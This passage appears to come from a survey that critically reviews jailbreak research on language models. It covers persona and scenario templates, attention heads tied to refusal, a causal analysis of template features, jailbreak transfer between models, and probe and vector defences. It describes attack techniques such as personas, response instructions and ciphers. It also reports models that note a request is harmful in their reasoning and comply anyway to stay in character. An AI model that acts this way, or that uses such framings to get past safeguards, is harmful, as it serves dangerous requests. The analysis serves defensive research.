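| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

Undoing the scenario's effect in this way made all four models safer on harmful requests, but it made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Llama's average combines two layers with very different results. Editing one layer cut harmful compliance by 28 points and raised unnecessary refusals by less than 1 point. The same kind of edit at the next layer cut harmful compliance by 81 points but raised unnecessary refusals by 66 points.

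The rate of unnecessary refusals is also a poor measure of how much the edit harms helpfulness when the template has already ruined the answers. With the military template, Gemma gave useful help for only 9% of harmless requests before the edit, and 82% of its answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit at one layer, it refused every harmless request, but the share of answers with useful help rose to 43% because some refusals included a helpful alternative.

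When the persona was also present, the same kind of edit had a much smaller effect on Llama and Qwen2.5 and almost none on Qwen3. Only Gemma's harmful compliance fell by nearly as much as before (68 points). An edit that undoes the persona but leaves the scenario and instructions in place changed harmful compliance by less than 4 points on every model except Gemma, where it fell by 16.

### Three attention heads in Llama

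Chowdhury and colleagues then used the security exercise template to look for the parts of Llama responsible for these effects. They recorded the outputs of individual attention heads on prompts without the scenario and inserted them when Llama processed the same prompts with the scenario, again at the tokens where the answer begins. Replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points on 258 requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6).

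Two random groups of three heads from the same layer changed it by +0.4 and +16.3 points. A third group lowered it by 37.2 points, but that group included one of the selected heads. The result is therefore specific to the selected heads, at least for this template. The researchers had chosen those heads using other requests, but 230 of the 258 test requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project, which may have guided the search.

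The response instructions depended on different parts of the model. Replacing the output of one feed-forward module, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, lowered harmful compliance by 33.3 points. Replacing three attention heads in another layer lowered it by 29.5 points.

The reverse tests had weaker effects. Inserting the scenario heads' outputs into prompts without a scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and doing the same with the instruction heads raised it by only 1.2 points. These heads can therefore be important to a jailbreak but not enough to produce one on their own.

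Replacing the scenario heads' outputs raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. This appears much more selective than shifting whole hidden states, but the test could hardly detect damage to ordinary answers because only 14% of the harmless requests had received useful help before the replacement.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the scenario heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Moving the heads' outputs from prompts about carrying out an activity to prompts about analysing it lowered harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But moving them between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25 in another. Because the heads also respond to wording, their function remains uncertain.

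The researchers also failed to find a pathway between the parts. If the feed-forward module worked through the instruction heads in a later layer, restoring those heads to their original outputs should have weakened its effect, but on 32 requests the effect stayed at 40.6 points. They therefore claim only that these parts influence refusal. They have not shown that the parts act through the fading contrast, or how a signal about harm would travel from the request to the answer.

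### Models that note the risk and comply

Other evidence suggests that a persona can stop a model from refusing even when the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* reports that the DAN template suppresses the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B while the harmfulness direction stays active. It does not find this pattern for the other two kinds of attack it examines.

Qin and colleagues looked for the same separation in the reasoning that some models write before answering. They had GPT-4o mini check whether the reasoning identified the request as harmful and whether it argued that the model had to comply to stay in character. The figures below are for villain personas with a full scenario.

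| Model | Reasoning notes the risk | Reasoning appeals to staying in character | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 17% | 4% |

These rates imply that in many cases the models wrote that a request was harmful and answered it anyway. Qwen3-32B noted the risk in 66% of cases and gave a harmful answer in 86%, so it did both in at least 52%. The minimum overlap is 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28% for Qwen3-8B.

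Qin and colleagues also state that in 92% of successful villain attacks, the reasoning justified compliance after identifying the harm. This can't be true of the first three models in the table. On Qwen3-32B, 92% of the successes would be 79% of all cases, but the model noted the risk in only 66% of cases. The 92% probably counts every appeal to staying in character, whether or not the model had noted any harm. GPT-OSS-20B noted the risk most often and almost never complied, so noting the risk can also go with refusing.

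In 93.5% of cases, a judge that saw only the model's written reasoning correctly predicted whether the model would comply. The reasoning therefore usually agrees with the decision, but as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, it may not reveal what caused it. A model could have decided first and written a justification afterwards.

Training a model to reject the justification is a more direct test, because the model should then comply less often if the justification matters. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 180 examples in which the model identifies the pressure to stay in character, checks for real harm and refuses in the character's voice. The attack success rate on held-out cases fell from 25.8% to 8.6%. However, a different model trained on general safety reasoning had a rate of 5.0% on the same cases, so the improvement may have come from training in refusal rather than from learning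 to reject this particular argument.

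## A causal analysis of 37 prompt features

Chowdhury and colleagues varied three components, while Pan, Lu and colleagues covered 37 prompt features in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. Their system, Causal Analyst, infers which features cause harmful answers. The attribution is observational, but the researchers claim to find causes rather than associations, and they follow up by rewriting prompts to strengthen the features they identified.

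### Templates, answers and labels

Pan and colleagues took some of their 100 templates from public sources and wrote others themselves. The templates fall into three families. Encryption templates disguise text or require unusual input and output formats. Hijacking templates dictate phrases, change the model's task or feed it false information. Setting templates give the model an identity, a situation or a set of principles. The researchers tried every template with each of 50 requests on seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts.

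A language model then gave each answer one or more of five labels: harmful, warning, refusal, guidance towards better conduct, or neutral. It was instructed to judge by Chinese law and values, with attention to political topics. One example request is about what has changed since artificial intelligence became self-aware, and one example of a harmful answer is an insult to a celebrity. "Harmful" therefore covers milder content here than in most jailbreak studies.

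Simple programs measured features such as template length, and GPT-4o labelled those that need interpretation, such as a commanding tone. Three features are central to the results. "Positive character" means the template gives a character idealised good qualities. "Number of task steps" counts the separate procedures the model has to carry out, and "number of background info" measures how much supplementary detail the template supplies.

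Three of the seven models are different sizes of Qwen from 2023. The others are Baichuan2, also from 2023, and Llama 3, GLM-4 and GPT-4o from 2024. Templates still work on later models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective it tested, but this doesn't show that the same features still matter.

### What an arrow in a causal graph means

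A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. Each arrow makes a prediction about what would happen if someone intervened. Zhao and colleagues define the average effect of a yes-or-no variable *x* on an outcome *y* as

effect = average *y* after setting *x* to 1 − average *y* after setting *x* to 0

Comparing prompts that happen to differ in *x* can give a very different result. Suppose skilled authors wrote 50 templates and beginners wrote 50. The skilled authors' templates succeed 50% of the time and the beginners' 10%, with or without a positive character. But 40 of the skilled authors' templates have a positive character, compared with 10 of the beginners'. Templates with the character then succeed 42% of the time and those without it 18%, although adding the character to a template would not change its success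 rate.

A program can correct for such a difference only if the data include it, and the author's skill is not one of the 37 features. Even complete data may leave the graph uncertain, because observations can often only narrow the possibilities to a set of graphs that fit equally well (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021, *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*).

### How the method learns the graph

Causal Analyst relies on a method that Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *DAG-GNN*, developed for learning graphs with neural networks. The method looks for a table of weights, one for each possible arrow, that allows it to reconstruct the data well. To rule out loops, it requires

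trace[(*I* + α *A*∘*A*)^*m*] = *m*

where *A* is the table of weights, *A*∘*A* squares each weight, *I* is the identity matrix, *m* is the number of variables and α is a positive constant. Raising the table to a power adds up routes along the arrows, and the trace picks out the routes that return to where they started. If there are none, the trace equals *m*. The method finally discards arrows with small weights.

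Pan and colleagues added a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that converts each prompt into a list of numbers. They multiplied these numbers by the feature labels and answer types, and trained the system to keep the product close to the labels. The graph learner works on this product.

With 37 features and five answer types, a table of all pairs has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries. The researchers allowed only 628 of these arrows, following three rules:

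- Within a family, arrows run from the general type to more specific features, never back.
- No arrow connects features of different families.
- Features of any family can affect general properties of the prompt, such as its length, and the type of answer.

These rules determine some of the results in advance. For example, an arrow from "encryption" to a particular kind of encryption reflects how the researchers defined their categories. The second rule also excludes links between families, even though jailbreak writers often combine a persona with a set opening.

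The final graph has 213 arrows. Two older methods produced graphs with 174 and 381 arrows on the same problem. Pan and colleagues report that their graph contains all 174 arrows of the smaller graph, and that the larger graph contains all 213 of theirs. The shared arrows are less likely to be a quirk of one method, but all three graphs depend on the same labels and templates.

Individual arrows may also be wrong. DAG-GNN assumes that the observations are independent. Yu and colleagues tested it on protein measurements from human immune cells, for which biologists had an accepted graph of 20 arrows. It produced 18 arrows, of which 8 were correct and 3 pointed the wrong way.

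Methods of this kind can also be sensitive to units of measurement. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, tested NOTEARS, the forerunner of DAG-GNN, on simulated data with a known graph. It came close to the correct graph, but reversed an arrow when they rescaled the variables to have equal variance. Reisach and colleagues explain that NOTEARS's measure of fit favours arrows from low-variance to high-variance variables. DAG-GNN uses a related measure, so it may have the same weakness, especially with data that mix yes-or-no labels and token counts. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proves that scores based on likelihood can solve this problem by making the best-fitting graph independent of scale.

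The prompt comes before the answer, so the causal direction from feature to answer is clear, but the arrows between features are much less certain. One path in Pan and colleagues' graph runs from the presence of a question to the number of languages, then to template length, a commanding tone and finally a harmful answer. It is hard to see how asking a question would change the number of languages in a template. Such errors matter because only features with an arrow straight to the answer type count as direct causes, and the other arrows can affect which features qualify.

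### The features named as causes

For each answer type, the paper lists the five direct causes that occur with it most often:

| Answer type | Direct causes listed |
|---|---|
| Harmful | Encryption type, positive character, background task, task steps, background information |
| Warning | Encryption type, positive character, background task, task steps, background information |
| Refusal | Encryption type, direct rephrasing, positive character, background task, background information |
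| Guidance | Scrambled characters, positive character, background task, task steps, question |
| Neutral | Character encryption, direct rephrasing, opposite response, background task, task steps |

("Background task" means that the template implies conditions without stating them.)

The lists for harmful answers and warnings are identical, and four of the same five features appear under refusals. The lists can overlap without contradicting each other because a feature that turns refusals into harmful answers affects how often each occurs, and because a harmful answer with a warning gets both labels. But the lists then identify features that affect how models respond in general. The table does not show whether a feature makes an answer type more or less common, so a developer could not tell from it which features help an attack.

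The paper is also inconsistent about scrambled characters, which it calls "character disorder". The text describes them, along with positive character, as a direct driver of harmful answers, but the table lists them only under guidance. They may also have an arrow to harmful answers but fall outside the top five.

The result for positive character seems to conflict with the experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which morally exemplary personas roughly halved attack success. The two groups may define good character differently. One of Pan and colleagues' example templates casts the model as a fearless scholar, which praises the character's intellect but gives little indication of its morals. The templates with positive characters may also have shared some other feature that made them effective, as in the invented example.

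A single graph for all templates, requests and models can only describe an average. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different strategies may work through different internal concepts, and that the same strategy may work for requests about violence but not cyberattacks. Its method therefore explains one successful jailbreak at a time, by searching for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse. The list of direct causes also omits interactions, which were large in the test by Chowdhury and colleagues.

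### A hundred templates and 35,000 attempts

Each template is used in 350 attempts (50 requests on seven models) with the same wording. If a template is unusually effective, it raises the success rate across all 350 attempts and makes every feature it contains look more effective. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) advises researchers to correct for such grouping when whole groups receive a treatment together, as happens here, where each template is a group and its features are the treatment.

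*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives a standard formula for how much grouping inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing 35,000 by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

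| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35,000 |
| 0.02 | 8 | about 4,400 |
| 0.1 | 36 | about 975 |
| 0.3 | 106 | about 330 |
| 1 | 350 | 100 |

The correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because templates differ greatly in strength, as Liu and colleagues found even between versions of DAN.

Suppose half the templates have a feature and about 30% of attempts succeed. Treating all attempts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points for the difference between the two halves. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so a 3-point difference that looked conclusive could easily be chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to calculate the correction from the data without assuming a correlation.

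The researchers have only 100 templates from which to separate the effects of 37 features, fewer than three per feature. Testing more requests or models would not solve this problem, because it would make each template's success rate more precise without adding templates.

The same problem affects the validation. Pan and colleagues set aside 5,000 attempts to test how well their system predicts the type of answer, but they divided the data by answer type instead of by template. The system had therefore almost certainly seen the test templates during training, with other requests or models. Its F1 score of 0.81, which balances missed labels against false ones, measures how well it handles familiar templates. Testing it on unfamiliar ones would require setting aside whole templates.

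### Shuffling the data

To check the graph, Pan and colleagues shuffled which features went with which answers and retrained the system. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78, and the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.66. The original data therefore contain associations between features and answers that shuffling destroys.

But shuffling would remove a misleading association as completely as a causal one. In the invented example, it would eliminate the 24-point gap between templates with and without a positive character, even though the character had no effect.

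The 78 remaining arrows must all be in the original graph too, because Pan and colleagues report 135 changes between the two graphs, which is exactly 213 − 78. Many of these arrows may connect features with each other, since shuffling only the answers can leave those links intact. Any that point to an answer type would be products of the method or its constraints.

A stricter test would keep each template's 350 answers together and shuffle the feature labels between templates. This would show how many arrows appear by chance with only 100 templates.

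### Strengthening the features

The follow-up experiment is better evidence because it changes the prompts. Pan and colleagues had a language model weaken selected features in their prompts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to turn the weakened versions back into the originals. This "enhancer" takes a prompt and the name of a feature and writes a version in which that feature should be stronger. They tested it on prompts from their own collection and on harmful requests from the public benchmarks StrongREJECT and TwinBreak.

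| Model | Own prompts, before → after | StrongREJECT, before → after | TwinBreak, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.7% → 28.0% | 6.7% → 12.8% | 12.0% → 18.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 35.6% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 11.0% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3 | 14.3% → 15.1% | 1.7% → 3.6% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| GLM-4 | 34.9% → 38.1% | 10.0% → 17.7% | 24.0% → 29.9% |

Attack success rates rose in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3 percentage points on the researchers' own prompts and 7 on each benchmark. The paper emphasises relative gains, which can make small changes look large. For example, Llama 3's 115% gain on StrongREJECT is a rise of about 2 points from what appears to be one success in 60. The benchmark rates are consistent with scoring 13 rewritten versions of each request separately. If the researchers did this, the gains do not come from choosing the best of several tries.

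The rewriting therefore probably increased attack success on some of these models, most clearly on Baichuan2. It is less clear that the named features caused the increase. The enhancer learned to reproduce complete jailbreak prompts, so it may also add other techniques common in them. This matters most for the benchmarks if their requests have no template, because almost any jailbreak wording might then increase attack success.

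The paper's worked example shows the problem. The enhancer was meant to add task steps to a prompt that Llama 3 had refused. It added an instruction to end the answer with a set phrase, and Llama 3 then complied. That instruction is arguably another step, but it is also a response instruction, and the prompt already had one for how to begin the answer.

Pan and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that longer prompts work better regardless of content. Their rewritten prompts averaged 146 tokens, up from 137. Padding the originals to 144 tokens with meaningless symbols gave success rates of 23.8% and 24.7% on Qwen, depending on the symbol, compared with 28.0% for the rewritten prompts. On Llama 3, padding slightly lowered success. This shows that the content of the added text matters, but padding with meaningless symbols is a weak control for a rewrite. A better control would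 use the same enhancer to strengthen features that are not causes in the graph, since an equal rise in success would mean that the graph had contributed nothing.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied the same difficulty in reward models, which score answers during training. They found that language models asked to change one attribute of a text also change others, such as grammar and length, and that this can seriously bias the measured effect. Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to task steps, it would mean having a model remove steps from a template and then having it add steps to the result:

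effect = success with steps removed, then added − success with steps removed

Both versions have been rewritten, so side effects such as tidier grammar tend to cancel out. Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and do not interact with the attribute under study. The second condition is doubtful for jailbreak templates, whose components often interact, but the comparison would still be fairer than comparing an original with a single rewrite.

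### Removing the template

Pan and colleagues also trained a model to remove the template and restate the user's intent in plain words, so that later safety checks could assess it. This defence cut the strengthened prompts' success rate on Qwen from 28.0% to 5.0% on the researchers' own collection and from 12.8% to 0.1% on StrongREJECT.

The restatements often differed from the reference versions, averaging 21.7 out of 100 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. Some of the fall may therefore have come from changing or losing the request. A version trained without the causal graph scored 16.2, so the graph seems to have helped. But it could have helped even if its arrows showed only associations, because separating a request from its template requires recognising the template's usual features, whether or not they cause harmful answers.

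## Which jailbreaks carry over between models

Pan and colleagues pooled the results of seven models, which leaves open whether template features work in the same way on each. Researchers usually test something simpler, whether a whole prompt that succeeds on one model also succeeds on another. A template can transfer in this sense even when the effects of its components do not, as in this invented example:

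| Components present | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Persona only | 50% | 5% |
| Response instructions only | 5% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

The template works equally well on both models, but for different reasons. Training that neutralised the persona would cut the template's success rate to 5% on model X but only to 50% on model Y.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation transfers from one kind of attack to another. If one kind changes a model's activations in a certain way, they can check whether other kinds have the same effect on that model. Success in any one of these three tests is weak evidence of success in the other two.

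### Whole prompts and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested how well whole prompts transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attacks to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million answers in all. The attacks included AIM, the response instructions written by Wei and colleagues, several ciphers, and requests that another model had rewritten to be more persuasive.

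The ten answers matter because a model can respond very differently to the same jailbreak each time. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores spanned the full scale from 0 to 1. A study that takes only one answer from each model could therefore record a failure to transfer when the prompt would also have failed on a second try at the original model.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same harmless instructions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. For every instruction, they listed its nearest neighbours, the instructions with the most similar hidden states in that model. They then compared the lists:

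similarity = average share of neighbours that the two models have in common

If each list has 100 neighbours and the two models' lists share 28 on average, the similarity is 0.28. The measure compares which instructions are neighbours in each model rather than the activations, so it works for models with different sizes and vocabularies.

Prompts transferred more often when the two models were similar and when the prompt was strong on the source model. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the correlation with similarity as loose, though tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of very similar models had low transfer. But the 190 pairs come from only 20 models, and models in the same family tend to be the most similar. Models in a family may also share training data, and developers often train smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones. The correlation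 alone can't separate these influences.

An audience member also objected that a Llama model before and after refusal training would represent harmless instructions almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones, so similar representations cannot guarantee that two models share a weakness. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that a correlation measured on harmless prompts is more impressive because those prompts have no direct connection to refusal.

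### Making one model resemble another

To test for more than a correlation, Angell and colleagues made models more similar. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to harmless instructions. Such training can weaken a model's safeguards, so they added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals. They used no jailbreaks and never sent the teacher a harmful request. Similarity between Gemma 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These increases are large, since few pairs in the original comparison exceeded 0.5.

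The researchers then measured

transfer rate = average success on the teacher of prompts that are strong on the student

The rate rose for all three pairs, no matter how strictly they defined "strong." Angell called some of these gains marginal, and the gains were larger for the larger models.

The teacher and the 10,329 prompts had not changed, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. The transfer rate could rise only because a different set of prompts now counted as strong on the student. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them succeed on the teacher. If training makes the student resist 30 of the prompts that the teacher also resists, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 57% (the same 40 prompts out of 70).

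The AIM template had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B usually resisted it. After training on Llama's harmless answers, the Qwen model mostly resisted it too. Here the student (Qwen) acquired the resistance of its teacher (Llama), whereas Angell and colleagues conclude that students inherit the teacher's vulnerabilities. Both outcomes support the broader claim that similar models respond to similar prompts.

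A second test avoids much of this problem. The researchers used GCG to develop new attacks on each student before and after the training. Attacks developed on the trained students succeeded more often on the teachers, with a relative gain of around 50% for one pair and more for the largest. This is better evidence that resemblance helps attacks transfer, but it doesn't show that similar hidden states are the cause, because the students also learned the teachers' style of answering. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help show whether resemblance to the particular teacher matters. The published abstract describes this experiment slightly more cautiously than an earlier version did, replacing "causally" with "systematically".

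*One Leak Away* (2025) gives further evidence that a shared base model helps jailbreaks transfer. It reports that classifiers using the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat could predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version of that model. Accuracy was about 75% or higher from the middle layers onwards, even for a version that the classifiers had not been trained on.

Two models can still be vulnerable to the same text when they represent it differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this for a simple case, in which two networks give the same output for every input but have different internal representations. An attack on the input works on both networks, but a change to one network's hidden states need not work on the other. In the paper's experiments with language models, attacks directly on hidden states jailbroke the targeted model but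 did not transfer. A direction that controls refusal in one model may therefore not control it in another, even if the same templates work on both.

### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues also report that persona attacks transferred far more often than cipher attacks. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models.

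In the talk, Angell used "persona" broadly to cover PAIR, appeals to authority and claims of an educational purpose, many of which give the model no character to play. Most of these attacks also rewrite the request. The comparison is therefore better evidence about persuasive context in general than about the persona component of a template. AIM, a persona in the narrower sense, worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

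A simpler explanation for the poor transfer of ciphers is that many of the 20 models are small and may fail to decode the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. In an example from the talk, a model given a request with the vowels removed replied with generic advice that would not help an attacker. To compare safety training, researchers would have to test only models that can answer harmless requests in the same cipher.

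### Components on different models

Evidence about whether component effects transfer is more mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that adding response instructions to a scenario helped the attack much more on Qwen3 than on the other three models on average. The villain personas tested by Qin and colleagues raised attack success on some models and lowered it on others. Combinations can be just as unreliable. In tests by Bugnot and colleagues, no pair of rewritings worked better than each of its two rewritings alone on all three models.

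A jailbreak's effects may be more consistent within a model family. *Hannibal Mistral* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, reports that even a simple persona stopped six recent Mistral models from refusing harmful requests. The post also describes Mistral models as very easy to jailbreak, so these models may refuse poorly in general rather than being particularly susceptible to personas.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied the same attacks to five open models and found that they ranked differently on nearly every one. The table gives the success rates of the median and best attacks.

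| Model | Median attack | Best attack | Success rate of best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | Encyclopedia article with a title | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | Developer mode template | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | Compliant opening | 14% |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | AIM | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | Compliant opening | over 60% |

A compliant opening was the best attack on models from two families, but it succeeded at least four times as often on one as on the other. Even results for a single template can differ between studies of nominally the same model. Chu and colleagues found that a developer mode template with the same name never succeeded on Llama 3.1.

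### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether different attacks succeed for the same internal reasons. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and counted 10,800 attempts, which probably include the 300 requests without an attack. For each model, they trained probes to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether the attack would succeed.

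A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of success = sigmoid(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the hidden state, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A nonlinear probe can also learn combinations, for example that a feature predicts success only when another is absent. The researchers used equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

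On new prompts from attack methods they had been trained on, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher only on Ministral, which the paper describes as having no safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

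Kirch and colleagues give more exact figures in a 2024 version of the study, which covered only Gemma-7B. On familiar methods, the linear probe was 93% accurate and the nonlinear one 87%. On omitted methods, the averages fell to 64% and 59%. The nine tests had 1,076 prompts in total, so chance is unlikely to explain the linear probe's 64% average. A little of what that probe learned did carry over to the omitted methods.

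The fall in accuracy may exaggerate how different the attacks are. Hidden states cluster by attack method, and success rates differ greatly between methods, so a probe can predict success by identifying the method. If one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that only identifies the method will be right 90% of the time. Identifying the method doesn't help when all the test prompts come from one omitted method and half of them succeed. The test on omitted methods is therefore harder both because the method is new and because the probe has to separate successes from failures within it. Testing the original probes within each familiar method would show how much of the fall comes from the second reason.

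### Editing what the probes detect

A probe might detect features that merely accompany success. To test for a causal role, the researchers changed the model's hidden states in the direction that a probe associated with success or failure, while it read the prompt and wrote its answer. These are the results for Gemma-7B in the 2024 version:

| Edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Towards success, nonlinear probe | 74% |
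| Towards success, linear probe | 26% |
| None | 17% |
| Towards failure, linear probe | 12% |
| Towards failure, nonlinear probe | 6% |

The researchers limited the strength of the edits so that the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at 51%. In the later version with five models, Kirch and colleagues report that edits towards success nearly doubled the attack success rate, much less than the fourfold increase on Gemma in 2024.

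These edits show that the features the probes use can affect refusal, but not that ordinary jailbreaks work by changing those features, since the edits could move hidden states into positions that no prompt would produce.

The researchers also infer that the relevant features are nonlinear, because edits based on nonlinear probes had larger effects. But in the 2024 version, the linear edit added the same vector every time, while the nonlinear edit took 34 adjustment steps for each set of hidden states. The extra adjustment could account for part of the difference in effect. The linear probe also predicted success better on both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, which doesn't support the idea that its features were the wrong kind.

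### A vector that blocks several kinds of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion using older open models. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the hidden state for a bare request from the hidden state for the same request inside the jailbreak, and averaged over many requests:

jailbreak vector = average of (state with jailbreak − state without)

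They then subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak from the model's hidden states while it processed another type. This made the other type less effective, even when the two had little wording or approach in common. In the version published in March 2026, Ball and colleagues conclude that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism."

They suggest that this mechanism may be a weaker representation of harm. Effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's representation of the prompt's harmfulness, measured along a harmfulness direction. But the size of the reduction did not correspond to how often each type of jailbreak succeeded, so a weaker representation cannot be the whole explanation. This explanation also fits poorly with the results of Chowdhury and colleagues, whose templates left most of the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless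 requests intact where the model reads the request.

Subtracting one jailbreak's vector could also restore refusal under another jailbreak without reversing what made that jailbreak work. The subtraction moves the hidden state towards its usual position for a bare harmful request, which the model normally refuses. The refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues shows that a single edit can have such a general effect.

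### How far the two results conflict

Both results could be true of the same model. Suppose, in a much simplified case, that two features weaken refusal:

refusal strength = 10 − *x* − *y*

The model refuses whenever the result is above 5. One attack raises *x* by 2 to 8, depending on the request, and another does the same to *y*. Each succeeds on some requests and fails on others. A probe trained on the first attack learns to predict success from *x*. It can't predict when the second attack will succeed, because *x* stays at 0 during that attack.

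The attack on *x* raises *x* by 5 on average. Subtracting 5 from *x* during the attack on *y* gives a refusal strength of 15 − *y*, which is at least 7, so the model refuses every time. The vector from one attack blocks the other completely, although the two attacks use different features. Ball and colleagues tested whether an edit at the same point can stop different attacks, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether the same features predict the attacks' success.

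The studies also covered different attacks. Ball and colleagues left out the Base64 and ROT13 ciphers, which are among the attacks most likely to work differently. Kirch and colleagues included prompts with letters replaced by symbols and attacks produced by automated search. A mechanism shared by role-play and persuasion might not extend to these.

The remaining conflict is over interpretation. Kirch and colleagues describe the features as "distinct, non-overlapping," a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because average accuracy on unfamiliar attacks was above chance. Ball and colleagues infer a common mechanism from an edit that might reduce attack success whatever mechanism each attack uses. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same models and attacks, including ciphers, and test whether a prompt's position along one attack's vector predicts success within another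 attack.

### Separating the goal from the framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, look for what attacks have in common without assuming that they all use the same framing. They treat every prompt as a combination of a goal (what the user wants) and a framing (how the prompt presents it). The jailbreaks they study keep a harmful goal and change the framing.

Their model of the decision treats it as a weighing of considerations:

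total = weights set by the framing · (rewards − penalties of the task)

The model complies if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a harmful task scores +4 for helpfulness and −10 for harm, and the threshold is 0. A plain request that weights both at 0.5 totals −3, so the model refuses. A story that shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 totals 2.6, so the model complies although its assessment of the harm has not changed. This would explain why some models note a risk and answer anyway, but the researchers assume the formula. It leaves out cases such as BreakFun, where the format also makes the harm harder to recognise.

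To separate goal from framing inside a model, Farzam and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share one and differ in the other. They trained a small module to convert each hidden state into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing, without altering the language model. Prompts with the same goal should have similar goal lists, and prompts with the same framing should have similar framing lists. The training also penalises overlap between the lists and requires the two together to hold enough information to reconstruct the hidden state. The researchers allow some overlap because some goals and framings cannot form a coherent prompt together.

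Their detector, FrameShield, looks for anomalies in the framing list, and they report that it improves detection across several families of language models. Because it does not need an example of every attack, it could in principle flag a framing it has never encountered, but only if the module represents that framing in a way that makes it stand out. The researchers prove that their training pairs contain enough information to recover the goals and framings, assuming that both sets are finite and that every member appears in at least one pair. The proof therefore does not cover framings outside the training set.

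The relevant test would train both the module and the detector without an entire type of framing, such as all fiction, and then evaluate them on it. The probe experiments show that new prompts with familiar framings would be too easy. The test should also include harmless stories and role-play, because an unusual framing is not itself evidence of a harmful goal.

### One weakness or several

The evidence suggests that jailbreaks exploit several weaknesses that partly converge on a shared refusal process. The same persona makes one model less safe and another safer, and probes lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, which would be hard to explain if there were only one weakness. But one jailbreak's vector can block others, which would be surprising if the weaknesses were entirely separate. The evidence for convergence is strongest for ordinary-language attacks on a single model and weakest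 for ciphers.

If this is right, a defence that strengthens refusal itself is more likely to work against new attacks than a detector trained on known ones, but it may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Angell and colleagues instead recommend classifiers outside the model, which developers can audit and update independently. Those classifiers would also need to be tested on unfamiliar attacks, since many are language models and may share some weaknesses with the models they protect.

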